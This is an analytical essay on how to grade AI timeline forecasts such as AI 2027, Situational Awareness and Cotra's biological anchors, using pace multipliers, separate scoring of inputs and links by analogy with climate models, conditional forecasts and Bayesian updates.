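The averages differ because 7 of the 15 predictions were about compute, the computing power available for AI, and compute growth was mostly on pace. If every prediction counts equally, compute gets 47% of the weight. For example, if the seven compute predictions had averaged 100%, the other eight would have averaged 53%. The group preferred averaging by category because it was fairly sure about compute and much less sure what AI would be able to do with it.

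Averaging by category also avoids counting the same success several times when forecasts about compute are linked. It still requires judgment about how to draw the categories, since merging two categories about coding into one would halve the weight of each.

### Two predictions worked by hand

*AI 2027* had the best score on SWE-bench Verified, the test of real software issues, rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The best actual score was 74.5%, so

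pace = (74.5 − 72) ÷ (85 − 72) = 2.5 ÷ 13 = 0.19.

For OpenAI's valuation it is easier to compare times than amounts. The company was worth $300 billion when the scenario came out in early April 2025. The scenario had the leading company at $500 billion in June, two to three months later, and OpenAI got there in October, after about six months:

pace = between 2 ÷ 6 and 3 ÷ 6 = 0.33 to 0.50.

Lifland puts the group's own figure at 44%, within this range. The revenue prediction did much better. Annualized revenue was about $20 billion, against a predicted $18 billion.

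The time-horizon result depends on which forecast is graded, because the graph that the group shared in April 2025 contained an error. METR's 80% time horizon grew at 0.66 times the pace of the curve on that graph, but at 1.04 times the pace of the path that the group's model implied for a superhuman coder in March 2027. The 0.66 figure is the right one for judging the published forecast, since readers saw that curve. For adjusting the scenario's remaining dates, 1.04 is more suitable because those dates fit the model rather than the faulty curve.

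With the figures the group has given, it is possible to rebuild the headline approximately:

| Category | Multiplier | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks | 0.19 | The SWE-bench calculation above |
| Time horizon | 0.66 | The graph with the error |
| Revenue and valuation | 0.80 | The group's figure |
| Speed-up of AI software research | 0.17 | The group's figure |
| Compute | 1.00 | An assumption, since it was "mostly on pace" |

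The mean is 56% and the median 66%, close to the published 58–66%. If the time horizon value is 1.04, the mean rises to 64% and the median to 80%. So the published range probably came from the faulty curve, and correcting it would have made the scenario look faster.

### How outsiders graded the same benchmarks

*Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), an outside grading from October 2025, was more generous and put the delay at "weeks, not months". It counted a SWE-bench score of 82% that Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached in late September by making several attempts in parallel and choosing among them. Its readers disagreed about what that score implied:

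| Reading of the SWE-bench result | Calculation | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| The target was nearly met after 5 months, not 4 | 4 ÷ 5 | 0.80 |
| Scores rose 12 points in 6 months, not 15 in 5 | 2 ÷ 3 points a month | 0.67 |
| At the latest rate, 85% will take 13 months, not 5 | 5 ÷ 13 | 0.38 |

The 72% starting point is also debatable. One commenter pointed out that the highest score on the benchmark's own website in April 2025 was 65.4%, and that the higher scores reported at the time relied on parallel attempts. If we instead measure from 65.4% to 74.5%, both achieved without parallel attempts, the multiplier is 9.1 ÷ 19.6 = 0.46, more than double the 0.19 above.

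OSWorld, a test of computer use, posed a different problem because its makers had replaced it with a corrected version by autumn 2025. The scenario had predicted a score of 65% by mid-2025. On the corrected version, Sonnet 4.5 scored 62% in late September, and a system that ran GPT-5 ten times scored 70% a few days later. The same commenter first estimated that progress on the original test was about 46% slower than predicted, then withdrew part of the argument after learning that some models did worse on the corrected version.

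All these readings are defensible, yet they range from 0.19 to 0.80, so half a year of data can establish little about pace. Dating a result a month earlier or later changes a five-month comparison by a fifth, but would change a three-year comparison by only about 3%.

### From a pace to a new date

If the pace stays constant, each event moves to

new date = start of the scenario + (months until the event in the scenario ÷ pace multiplier).

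*AI 2027* starts in April 2025 and shows AI going from full automation of coding to superintelligence over the course of 2027.

| Event | In the scenario | At 65% | At 75% | At 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takeoff begins | January 2027 (month 21) | December 2027 | August 2027 | March 2027 |
| Superhuman coder | March 2027 (month 23) | March 2028 | October 2027 | May 2027 |
| Takeoff ends | December 2027 (month 33) | June 2029 | December 2028 | April 2028 |

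The 65% column agrees with the group's February result that takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. The group then allowed for slower growth in training compute and in the number of human researchers, which moved the period to mid-2028 to mid-2030. Even this was faster in one respect than group members Kokotajlo and Lifland expected, since their medians for full coding automation were then 2029 and the early 2030s, respectively.

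The formula treats any shortfall as a slower pace, but a single grading can't distinguish a slower pace from a one-time delay. Nine months into the scenario, a pace of 65% puts reality at month 5.9, about three months behind. If that was a one-time delay and progress then matches the scenario's pace, takeoff would begin around April 2027. If progress continues at 65% of that pace, takeoff would begin in December 2027.

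Revising the estimate of the starting point can make a delay look like a lower speed. This happened with the speed-up of AI software research, or uplift, where the group's multiplier was only 0.17. Between April 2025 and the first grading, the authors lowered their estimate of the starting uplift. Their estimate for the end of 2025 was about the same as their original estimate for April.

Here is an invented case of that kind. In April, forecasters believe that uplift is 1.4 and predict 1.8 by December, so that uplift − 1 doubles from 0.4 to 0.8. They later conclude that the true figures were 1.2 in April and 1.4 in December:

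- Measured from the original start, uplift went from 1.4 to 1.4, and the pace is 0.
- Measured from the revised start, uplift − 1 doubled as predicted, and the pace is 1.

Kokotajlo has made essentially this defense, saying that the slope was about what the group had expected but the whole line was lower. He is right that 0.17 is a poor estimate of speed. Lower uplift is still a failure of the forecast, because the scenario started from a claim that its authors no longer believe. In the invented case, reality stays one doubling behind the forecast, so every later date that depends on uplift should be delayed by the same nine months, whereas dividing by 0.17 would delay them by many years.

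### The August regrading

In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, put the pace at 70–90%, depending on which measures they included and how they averaged them. Kokotajlo used about 75%. The group changed the set of predictions in several ways:

- It dropped the benchmark predictions for mid-2025 and the compute predictions for late 2025.
- It left out the compute of the leading Chinese company for lack of data.
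- It estimated uplift separately for public models and for those that companies use internally. In February it had graded both predictions with one number.

Dropping expired predictions makes sense if the aim is to measure the current pace, but it makes the two gradings hard to compare. It removed the bad SWE-bench result as well as compute predictions that had mostly done well. If the gradings were comparable, they would imply a recent acceleration. At 65% of the predicted pace, reality had covered 5.9 months of the scenario by the end of 2025, and at 75% it had covered 12.3 months by mid-August. The difference is 6.4 months of the scenario in about 7.4 months of real time, or 87% of the predicted pace. A group that regrades its forecast should also publish the result for the old set of predictions, so that readers can tell real acceleration from a change in the sample.

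The group wrote that a pace of 75% would bring an Automated Coder in mid-2027, but the table above gives October 2027 for a superhuman coder at that pace. The dates probably differ because an Automated Coder is a slightly easier milestone, which the scenario would reach around the start of 2027. Dividing 20 months by 0.75 gives about 27 months, which leads to late June 2027. Placing the milestone three months earlier in the scenario therefore moves the forecast four months earlier.

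Kokotajlo gave this method little weight. It moved his median forecast for an Automated Coder one month earlier, to November 2027. Halstead's median was January 2029 and Lifland's was January 2030, so the three forecasters' medians still spanned more than two years even though they agreed on how fast the scenario was coming true.

### What the numbers leave out

The group judged most of the qualitative predictions for 2025 to be on pace. As in the scenario, companies advertised computer-using agents as personal assistants but struggled to find users for them, while specialized coding agents began to change programmers' work. Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026) also describes large gains in coding and research but poor results for consumer agents, including a disappointing trial of OpenAI's checkout tool at Walmart.

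Some of these correct predictions were easy. The group acknowledges that its account of how companies train models to follow a written specification was already true when it was published. The scenario also got some things wrong. For example, it gave the leading company a lead of three to nine months, but the group estimates that the real lead among the top American companies is zero to two months.

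By August, the authors thought the section on early 2026, "Coding Automation", looked very good. The section on mid-2026, "China Wakes Up", looked worse, because they thought they would probably have heard if the Chinese government had merged the country's AI projects and made acquiring compute a high priority. They still considered the scenario's figure of 12% for China's share of compute reasonable, and they thought its six-month gap between Chinese and American models was close to the four months they measured.

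If a predicted event hasn't happened yet, we can only put an upper limit on its multiplier. For example, if the scenario put China's consolidation of its projects in month 14 and it hadn't happened by month 16.5, the pace for that event was below 0.85. The consolidation could be a little late, or it could never happen. Averages that leave out such events will be too high, because they include only predictions that have already begun to come true.

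The opposite mistake is to include events that have nothing to do with the speed of AI progress, such as the public-attention survey. AI doesn't improve more slowly when the public ignores it. The missed survey prediction should count in a grade of the whole scenario, but not in the pace used to adjust the date of an Automated Coder.

### Ahead of schedule in November

The picture changed on November 10, 2026. Lifland and colleagues used METR's investigation of Anthropic to estimate that AI was making the company's progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. That put AI-driven acceleration five months ahead of *AI 2027*. The calculation combines METR's 1.9-fold acceleration with its guess that perhaps 80% of the increase was due to AI:

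1 + 0.8 × (1.9 − 1) = 1.72.

Reality had reached month 24 of the scenario in month 19, a pace multiplier of 24 ÷ 19 = 1.26. In August, the closely related category of uplift had been the lowest. A jump from the lowest category to ahead of schedule in under three months more likely reflects poor measurement than a sudden change in AI. Even the most aggressive version of the forecasters' own model had given less than a 4% chance to an acceleration this large by November.

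How far ahead reality is depends on that 80%. The scenario had AI making software research 1.9 times as fast by the end of 2026. If software accounts for half of all progress and compute for the rest, this would make overall progress 1 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 1.45 times as fast. Here are some other readings of the Anthropic evidence:

- METR's central estimate, with 80% of the increase due to AI: 1.72, well ahead of the scenario.
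- The same estimate, with half due to AI: 1.45, roughly on schedule.
- The low end of METR's range, an overall speed of 1.3, with 80% due to AI: 1.24, behind schedule.

Naam gives a reason to take the second reading seriously. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano found that faster growth in spending and other inputs seemed to explain much of the acceleration, though their analysis doesn't establish how much AI contributed.

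Outsiders can't easily decide between these readings. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, but the company redacted the most important evidence. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) concluded without seeing the unredacted report that Anthropic had apparently crossed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Zvi was less surprised than most, noting that Anthropic's documentation for a model six weeks earlier had already estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5.

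Revenue is easier to check, and it was also ahead of the scenario. Todd compares the scenario's $38 billion for the largest AI company in September 2026 with Anthropic's actual figure of about $65 billion. If the scenario's $55 billion for 2026 refers to December, the scenario has revenue growing by about 13% a month, which would bring it to $65 billion in late January 2027. Reality was then a little over four months ahead, moving at about 1.25 times the scenario's pace. This matches the figure for AI-driven acceleration, probably by coincidence, but both are well above the 65% of the scenario's pace that the group published in February.

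### Slow or wrong?

An author who can freely choose a multiplier for a forecast's pace can make almost any forecast of growth fit, because some pace will match any increase in a single quantity. The method tests the forecast only if the same pace has to fit several quantities and the events have to come in the predicted order.

If *AI 2027* is merely slow, all its categories should be slow by about the same factor, apart from noise. A judge can check this in three steps:

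1. Before grading, state how far a category is likely to stray from the common pace by chance. Suppose the typical error in the first year is a factor of 1.5.
2. Take the base-2 logarithm of each multiplier, so that 2 and 0.5 are equally far from 1. Add up the squared distances from the mean.
3. Divide by (log₂ 1.5)² = 0.34. For five independent categories with normally distributed errors, the result should average 4 and exceed 9.5 only one time in 20.

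In the February reconstruction, the largest of the five multipliers is about 17 times the smallest (5.84 ÷ 0.34), far too wide a spread for a scenario that is only slow. But three of the multipliers have known problems. Replacing them with 0.46 for SWE-bench, 1.04 for the time horizon and 1 for uplift lowers the ratio to 2.9 and raises the typical (geometric mean) pace from 0.44 to 0.83.

This makes the February evidence inconclusive. The categories agree well only after the corrections are applied; before that, they are too far apart for one speed to describe them. Each correction has a good argument behind it, but all three favor the scenario, and nobody would have looked for them as hard if the grades had been high. The result also depends on the allowance for noise, since even the uncorrected figures would pass if the typical error were a factor of 2. This check is a weak test unless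 the forecaster fixes both the starting values and the noise allowance when publishing the scenario.

The authors' dual role is a concern for the same reason. They chose the predictions to grade, the starting values and the categories, though some of these choices counted against them, as with uplift. Outside gradings help less when they rely on the authors' work. *AI 2027 tracker one year of predictions vs reality* (2026) uses the AI Futures Project's grades among its reference points, and Todd takes his overall pace of 70–90% from the group. It would be better for the authors to publish the starting values and have someone else apply them.

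The tracker is more useful as evidence about the order of events. In April 2026 it listed 27 of the scenario's 53 predictions as confirmed, ahead or on track, 4 as behind, and 22 as only emerging or not yet testable. Most of the capability predictions were late, but some of the risks had come early. The scenario had an AI called Agent-2 reach a high level of hacking ability in early 2027, but about a year before that date Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of unknown security flaws. A speed multiplier can't correct the order of events, though this error matters less because the scenario's main argument doesn't require hacking to come late.

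Evidence about real research work could count more heavily against the scenario. Naam calculates that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, and that the original scenario overestimated these lengths more than a hundredfold. The forecasters had expected a gap between benchmark tasks and real ones. A constant gap wouldn't change the pace, but Naam finds that the gap is growing.

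OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives figures for a rough check. Between March and October, agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Fitting the time-horizon curve to these two points in each month gives:

| | March | October | Time to double |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task length at 50% success | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5 months |
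| Task length at 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

Agents improved about as fast on real research as on METR's tasks at 50% success, but they barely improved at 80%, which supports Naam's argument. The 80% estimate is fragile because it extends the curve well beyond the success rates OpenAI observed. If the October figure for the longer tasks had been 33% instead of 35%, the task length at 80% success would have been 24 minutes and the doubling time under eight months. Researchers may also give harder work to better agents, which would hide some of the improvement. Still, if benchmark results keep climbing while reliability on real work stays this low, the scenario will have been wrong about how the first leads to the second.

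AI 2027's most disputed step comes in early 2027, when Agent-2 makes human researchers nearly unnecessary. One skeptic who commented on the October 2025 grading expected little disagreement with the scenario before then, so if events keep pace with it until that point, that is no evidence against the skeptic's view.

A judge can decide now what would count against the scenario's step from automated coding to superintelligence. In the scenario, this step takes about a year, so at half speed it would take two. Suppose companies automate coding and keep developing AI as fast as they can, but four years pass without superintelligence. Progress on this step would be slower than a quarter of the scenario's pace, although earlier progress ran at more than half. The scenario would then be wrong about what automated coding leads to, even if superintelligence eventually arrived.

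## Scoring a forecast's assumptions apart from its conclusion

The step from automated coding to superintelligence assumes that one development leads to another. Many broader forecasts similarly assume that if inputs such as computing power grow at a given rate, abilities will grow at a predicted rate. A judge can score the inputs, the link between inputs and abilities, and the conclusion separately, because a forecaster may understand how AI improves but get the inputs wrong, or get the link wrong and still reach the right date by luck.

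### The test of old climate models

Climate projections have this form. The input is radiative forcing, the change that greenhouse gases and other influences make to Earth's energy balance. The link is the physics that turns forcing into warming. Future forcing depends on how much people emit, which climate scientists have no special ability to predict.

Hausfather, Drake and colleagues, in *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections*, compared 17 projections from 1970 to 2001 with the temperatures that followed. They first looked at warming over time, and 10 of the 17 were consistent with observations. They then looked at warming relative to forcing, using

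implied warming per doubling of CO₂ = 3.7 × (change in temperature ÷ change in forcing),

where 3.7 watts per square meter is the forcing from a doubling of CO₂. On this test, 14 of the 17 were consistent. (A projection passed if the 95% interval for its difference from the observations included zero.)

The best-known case is a 1988 projection by James Hansen and colleagues at NASA. They offered three scenarios for emissions and called the middle one, Scenario B, perhaps the most plausible. It overestimated later warming by about 54%, but its forcing also grew 27% faster than the real forcing. The two errors multiply:

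1.54 = 1.27 (inputs) × 1.21 (link).

A little over half of the error, measured in logarithms, came from the inputs. The remaining 21% error is within the uncertainty of the observations, so Scenario B failed the first test but passed the second.

Five projections went from failing to passing in this way, and one, by Mitchell in 1970, went from passing to failing. Its skill score against a no-change baseline was 0.91 for warming over time, the second best of the 17, but 0.41 for warming relative to forcing, the second worst. Allowing for forcing did not raise the models' average skill, which was 0.69 on both tests.

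In the table below, "right" means consistent with observations, given their uncertainty.

| | Link right | Link wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs right | Conclusion should be right. 8 projections, 5 of them right about warming | Conclusion should be wrong. 1 projection (Mitchell's), right about warming |
| Inputs wrong | Conclusion should be wrong, but the link is still useful. 6 projections, 4 of them right about warming | Conclusion should be wrong unless the errors cancel. 2 projections, neither right about warming |

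The counts don't match neatly because errors too small to fail a test can still add up or cancel. Mitchell's projection and several others from the 1970s assumed that the atmosphere adjusts to forcing at once, ignoring the heat that the deep ocean absorbs, so they overestimated the warming per unit of forcing. They also included only CO₂, which made their total forcing somewhat too low. The two errors roughly cancelled, so the projected temperatures were about right.

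Errors in a forecast's assumptions that cancel out once may not cancel out again. Suppose a forecaster expects training compute to grow tenfold and each tenfold increase to add 20 points to a benchmark score. Compute actually grows a hundredfold, and each tenfold increase adds 10 points, so the score rises by 20 points, as forecast. If compute then grows tenfold, as the forecaster expects, the score will rise by 10 points instead of 20.

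A forecaster who gets both the assumptions and the conclusion right may still have been lucky. RealClimate (2019), a blog by climate scientists, calls a 1972 projection by Sawyer the most accurate early model on both temperature and forcing, but describes this accuracy as somewhat lucky.

The second test is also limited, because it can correct for wrong inputs only if the real inputs followed a broadly similar path. Hansen's Scenario C failed the test, although Scenarios A and B came from the same model and passed. Scenario C assumed drastic emission cuts that left forcing roughly flat after 2000, and because warming lags behind forcing, the ratio of warming to forcing came out too high. An AI forecast that assumed steady growth in compute would have the same problem if that growth suddenly stopped.

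### *Situational Awareness* after one and two years

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page essay that divides into inputs, link and conclusion. He expected training compute and algorithmic efficiency each to grow by half an order of magnitude (about 3.2 times) a year, which together would multiply "effective compute" by ten every year. "Unhobbling" would add more by unlocking abilities that models already have, for instance by letting them use tools or reason at length.

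The assumption linking compute growth to the forecast's conclusion was that increasing effective compute about five orders of magnitude beyond GPT-4 would bring another jump in capability as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4. The conclusion was that it is "strikingly plausible" that models will be able to do an AI researcher's job by 2027.

At least four evaluations have followed, each with its own grading rule. An audit in June 2025 measured how far each quantity was from Aschenbrenner's straight line. In March 2026 Jamie Harris published *How did Leopold do?*, in which Anthropic's Claude graded the claims using web searches and Google's Gemini criticized the results. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (2026) graded each claim by whether it had come true, gained support or stayed on track by May 21. Another two-year scorecard gave each claim one of four grades, judged ambiguous claims by what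 a careful reader would have taken them to mean in 2024, and stated what evidence would change each grade.

| Evaluation | Compute and investment | Algorithms | Abilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-year audit | Investment on track, largest training cluster behind | About on track | Left out, apart from unhobbling |
| *How did Leopold do?* | Investment ahead | Ahead | Benchmarks broadly met, "drop-in coworker" not here yet, researcher-level AI unresolved |
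| *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* | Mostly came true or on track | Scaling claims broadly supported | Science benchmark fell on schedule |
| Two-year scorecard | On track, investment ahead | On track | Knowledge work on track, researcher-level AI unresolved |

The agreement on inputs is weaker evidence than it looks. The two-year scorecard took its verdict on effective compute from the one-year audit, which contains a mistake. The audit estimated that published improvements had made training 3.5 to 10 times as efficient since GPT-4, then calculated a yearly rate as if GPT-4 had been out for 15 months rather than 27. The corrected rate is 0.24 to 0.44 orders of magnitude a year instead of 0.4 to 0.8, which puts it below Aschenbrenner's 0.5. However, companies keep many improvements secret, so the true rate is probably higher. Epoch AI's estimate of threefold a year, cited in Astral Codex Ten's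 *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), is close to what Aschenbrenner expected.

Whether Aschenbrenner's compute forecast was too high or too low depends on which models count. By the audit's estimates, xAI's Grok 3 was about 0.4 orders of magnitude above the forecast, Claude Opus 4 was 0.24 below it, and Meta's unfinished Llama 4 Behemoth was 0.76 below. The highest and lowest differ by a factor of 14. The forecast was too low if only the largest training run counts, but too high for a typical leading model.

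*How did Leopold do?* graded Aschenbrenner's revenue forecast too harshly. It counted revenue as behind because the best figure in March 2026 was $60 billion a year, and he had forecast $100 billion by the middle of the year. But he had also expected $20–40 billion at the end of 2025, and steady growth from there to $100 billion would imply about $45–63 billion by late March. If the $60 billion figure is right, revenue was on schedule. Whether it then reached $100 billion on time depends on whose revenue counts, since OpenAI and Anthropic together had passed that figure by July, but neither had alone.

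### When the link cannot fail

Aschenbrenner's inputs were about right, but the link from those inputs to his conclusion is much harder to score. Some short-term predictions that relied on this link did well. When Aschenbrenner predicted that models would beat GPQA Diamond, a benchmark of graduate-level science questions, within "the next generation or two", Claude 3 Opus scored 60% on it. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* gives later scores of 88.4% for GPT-5 and 94.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

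The deadline for the main claim, about an AI researcher's job, is still a year away. At the forecast rate, models should by now have covered nearly four of the five orders of magnitude, but the essay doesn't specify what they should be able to do at that point. Epoch's finding in November that none of six models met its standard for employees is therefore evidence against the forecast but doesn't refute it. The claim also can't be given a log score, even after 2027, because "strikingly plausible" isn't a probability.

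Any forecast that relies on effective compute risks being circular. Researchers estimate algorithmic progress by measuring how much less compute a newer model needs to reach the same performance. If they count every unexplained improvement in performance as algorithmic progress, effective compute will predict performance whatever happens, because they used performance to measure it.

The audit had this problem with unhobbling. One piece of its evidence was that reinforcement learning had raised a DeepSeek model's score on a math competition from 15.6% to 71% with no extra pretraining. That is an improvement in ability, which the link was supposed to predict, so it can't also be an independent measurement of the input. A fair test would estimate algorithmic progress on one set of tasks and use that estimate to predict performance on another.

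The essay's political claims depended on a second link, between AI's abilities and how governments would react to them. Aschenbrenner expected the US government to take over the leading AI projects by 2027 or 2028. By May 2026 the labs had not merged, and the United States had loosened its controls on chip exports, which he had expected to tighten. Some of these deadlines have not yet passed, but the record so far fits the conjunction rule, since these claims depend on all the earlier ones.

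### Why biological anchors gave a late date

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on biological anchors, written for Open Philanthropy, underestimated how fast its inputs would grow. It used comparisons such as the computation in a human brain to estimate how much compute it would take to train a transformative AI with 2020 algorithms. It then projected how fast the available effective compute would grow. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) gives the report's median date as 2050.

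Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, argued in February 2026 that most of the report had held up. Progress had come largely from more compute, and Cotra's estimates for spending and chip prices were fairly close. The big error was algorithmic progress, which Cotra put at about 30% a year and Epoch AI at 200%. Cotra's main source was a study of image classifiers in which the compute needed for a fixed result halved every 16 months, or 68% progress a year. She lowered this figure because improving a transformative AI seemed harder than improving on a narrow benchmark. She wrote that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of the model.

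A rough calculation shows how much each input mattered. Alexander describes the gap to be crossed as about twelve orders of magnitude. The forecast growth in effective compute was about 2.5 times a year. (Alexander's post says 3.6, but that is also its figure for the real growth in physical compute, so it is probably a slip.) With constant growth from 2020, the dates are:

| Assumptions about growth | Effective compute, per year | Years needed | Date |
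|---|---|---|---|
| As forecast | 2.5× | 30 | 2050 |
| Algorithmic progress of 68%, as in the image study | 3.2× | 24 | 2044 |
| Algorithmic progress of 200% | 5.8× | 16 | 2036 |
| All inputs at Epoch AI's rates | 10.7× | 12 | 2032 |

The largest error was in the estimate of algorithmic progress, as Alexander says, and Cotra's decision to lower her estimate alone moved the forecast date about six years later. But correcting only the algorithmic progress error still gives a date four years later than correcting all the errors. Physical compute also grew faster than expected, partly because companies trained their models for longer, a factor left out of the forecast.

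The link in this forecast is the amount of compute that transformative AI requires, and nobody can fully score that estimate until transformative AI exists. Alexander thinks the middle estimates look sensible and that the extreme ones, such as the estimate based on all the computation done by animals over evolutionary history, cancel out. He also thinks the version in which an AI has to plan only seconds ahead has been ruled out, because models can already do such tasks and are not yet transformative.

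This is fairly generous to the link between inputs and date. Astral Codex Ten supports it with John Crox's 2025 update of a successor model by Tom Davidson, saying that Epoch AI's input figures brought that model's date to 2030. But Crox's own breakdown shows that better inputs alone did not produce that date. The faster inputs moved full automation only from 2040 to late 2034, and getting to about 2030 also required cutting the compute requirement by almost four orders of magnitude. That cut depends on Crox's guess that AI systems in late 2024 could automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks, so it can't settle whether the original requirement was too high.

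David Schneider-Joseph found a more basic weakness, reported in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422*. Cotra estimated that 2020 algorithms were about 2.5 orders of magnitude less efficient than the brain, partly by comparing dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. Those comparisons would have given much the same answer in 2000 or 2040. But if algorithms improve threefold a year, they gain 9.5 orders of magnitude in 20 years, so the same answer can't be right for all three dates. An error of one order of magnitude in the requirement moves the final date by about a year at Epoch AI's rates and by two and a half years at Cotra's slower rates.

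Eliezer Yudkowsky had objected at the time that a new approach to AI would overtake calculations of this kind. Alexander replies that none has, and treats the reasoning models of 2024 as too small a change to count. One critic disagrees, arguing that a model of training compute would miss the effect of extra compute used when answering. The critic has a point about the link between training compute and abilities, since abilities improved in a way that training compute did not predict. But inputs had grown faster than forecast, which had already made the conclusion wrong in the same direction, so the improvement doesn't explain away the input error.

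Separate scoring also assumes that forecasters choose their inputs before seeing the conclusion. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten suspected that if Cotra had used a higher rate of algorithmic progress, she would have adjusted something else to keep a respectable date. Alexander thought this unlikely because she had only one suitable study to work from. The commenter replied that when Cotra moved her median to 2040 in 2022, she made about five changes, none of which simply raised algorithmic progress, and attributed most of them to further thought and conversation. This shows that the model could produce an earlier date, though it doesn't prove anything about her motives. Forecasters can reduce this suspicion by publishing their inputs before running the model.

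Cotra's later forecasts depend much more on what AI can already do. After seeing Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026, she expected a time horizon of over 100 hours by the end of the year, up from the 24 hours she had forecast in January. In Planned Obsolescence she kept her 10% chance that AI research would be fully automated in 2026, and wrote that for the first time she saw no solid trend that ruled out full automation soon. If these forecasts do well, that will be evidence for her judgment but not for the biological anchors.

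A broader version of the report's argument has held up better. Karnofsky argued on his blog, Cold Takes, that if models keep growing and becoming more efficient at the estimated rates, even the report's more extreme compute requirements will probably become affordable this century. Growth has been faster than those rates, so the condition has been more than met so far.

*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* recounts that Hans Moravec, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg all forecast human-level AI from the number of operations a brain performs each second. Moravec first predicted 2010 and later 2040, while Kurzweil and Legg chose the late 2020s. One of these dates may well turn out to be right, but that would not by itself vindicate the method, because the same basic method also produced the others.

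### Scoring conditional forecasts after a slowdown

Since August 2026, the AI Futures Project's forecast dates have assumed that AI progresses as fast as is technically feasible. Halstead's 60% probability of an Automated Coder by January 2030 therefore means 60% if nobody deliberately slows that progress.

On a strict reading, the condition has already failed. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced in "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2" (November 2026) that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. It would still be silly to discard every forecast because of this delay. In "Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'" (December 2026), the AI Futures Project estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. The small effect is plausible, since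 Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues and the delay doesn't bind other companies.

The Project should therefore replace the yes-or-no condition with a limit, such as "unless deliberate slowdowns add more than six months". If the delay is below the limit, the judge extends the deadline by the estimated delay and scores the forecast as usual. If the estimate is uncertain, the judge can use a range. For example, slowdowns might have added between one and four months by January 2030. Halstead's forecast would then succeed if an Automated Coder arrived by the end of January and fail if none had arrived by the end of April. The result would be unclear only if one arrived between those dates.

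Above the limit, the judge can no longer score the date but can still score other parts of the forecast:

- the inputs up to the slowdown, such as growth in compute and algorithmic efficiency
- the link, by checking whether the compute that companies did use brought the predicted gains
- the forecaster's probability that such a slowdown would happen
- any separate forecast for a world with a slowdown

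The last two also let a judge compare a conditional forecaster with an unconditional one. Suppose someone gives a 70% chance of no major slowdown by 2030, a 60% chance of an Automated Coder in that case, and 30% otherwise. The overall probability is

0.70 × 0.60 + 0.30 × 0.30 = 0.51, or 51%.

The judge can score that 51% no matter what companies and governments do. The AI Futures Project considers the conditional version more informative, and it is probably right for questions about technology. But people who need to know when to expect automated research in the real world need the unconditional 51%.

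### Keeping conditions from becoming excuses

Forecasters can inflate their hit rate by invoking a forecast's conditions only after a miss. Suppose someone makes ten forecasts at 60%, and six come true. If the forecaster gets three of the four failures thrown out because of a slowdown, the hit rate rises to 6/7, or 86%. A judge therefore has to decide whether the condition held without considering the outcome and, if it did not, drop the successes as well as the failures.

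If a forecast assumes no slowdown and one occurs, the forecast should go unscored even when the event arrives on time. Otherwise, on-time arrivals would count as successes while late ones were excluded, and these cases could only improve the forecaster's record. Excluding an on-time arrival can feel unfair, since the event would presumably have arrived at least as early without the slowdown.

The climate test met this standard. Hansen and colleagues published their scenarios in 1988 and said which one they thought most plausible, other scientists estimated the real forcing, and Hausfather and colleagues applied the same correction to every projection. The correction gave good grades to five projections that had missed the warming and took one away from Mitchell's, which had got the warming right. A correction invented to excuse one failed forecast would not have lowered the grade of a successful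 one.

"As fast as is technically feasible" is harder to check than a level of forcing. Companies always have some reason to go slower than they could, such as tight budgets, safety tests or disagreements about strategy, and a forecaster could blame any of these if the forecast failed. Lifland and Jurkovic's earlier list of catastrophes, deliberate slowdowns and supply disruptions leaves less room for such excuses, though each item would still need a threshold.

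Published estimates of particular delays also help. The AI Futures Project estimated the effect of Anthropic's training delay at two to three days, so it can't plausibly blame that delay if an Automated Coder arrives a year late. An outside estimate made now would be even better, because the AI Futures Project was assessing a possible excuse for its own forecasts.

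## What near-term results say about long-run and undated claims

A forecast that AI will automate most research within decades could take decades to resolve, and a claim with no date may never resolve. Still, people often cite recent AI results for or against such claims. A result supports a broad claim only to the extent that it was more likely if that claim is true than if a rival claim is true.

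### How far one result should move a broad view

In July 2025, AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Three years earlier, experts had given this an 8.6% chance of happening by 2025 and superforecasters 2.3%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

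Suppose these two numbers came from rival views about whether AI will automate most research by 2045. The gold had an 8.6% chance on the fast view, that it will, and a 2.3% chance on the slow view, that it won't. The result multiplies the odds of the fast view by the ratio of the two chances, 8.6/2.3 ≈ 3.7. Someone who gave the fast view a 20% probability would move from odds of 0.25 to 0.93, or a probability of about 48%.

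That is a big shift for one contest, and it relies on there being only two views. Both made the gold very unlikely, which suggests that something was wrong with both. Here is the same update with a third view that had expected faster progress:

| View | Probability before | Chance it gave the gold | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 70% | 2.3% | 19% |
| Fast | 20% | 8.6% | 21% |
| Very fast | 10% | 50% | 60% |

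The fast view becomes hardly any more probable, because nearly all the probability the slow view loses goes to the third view. People who say a surprising result confirms their position should therefore check whether they expected it or were only a little less surprised than their opponents.

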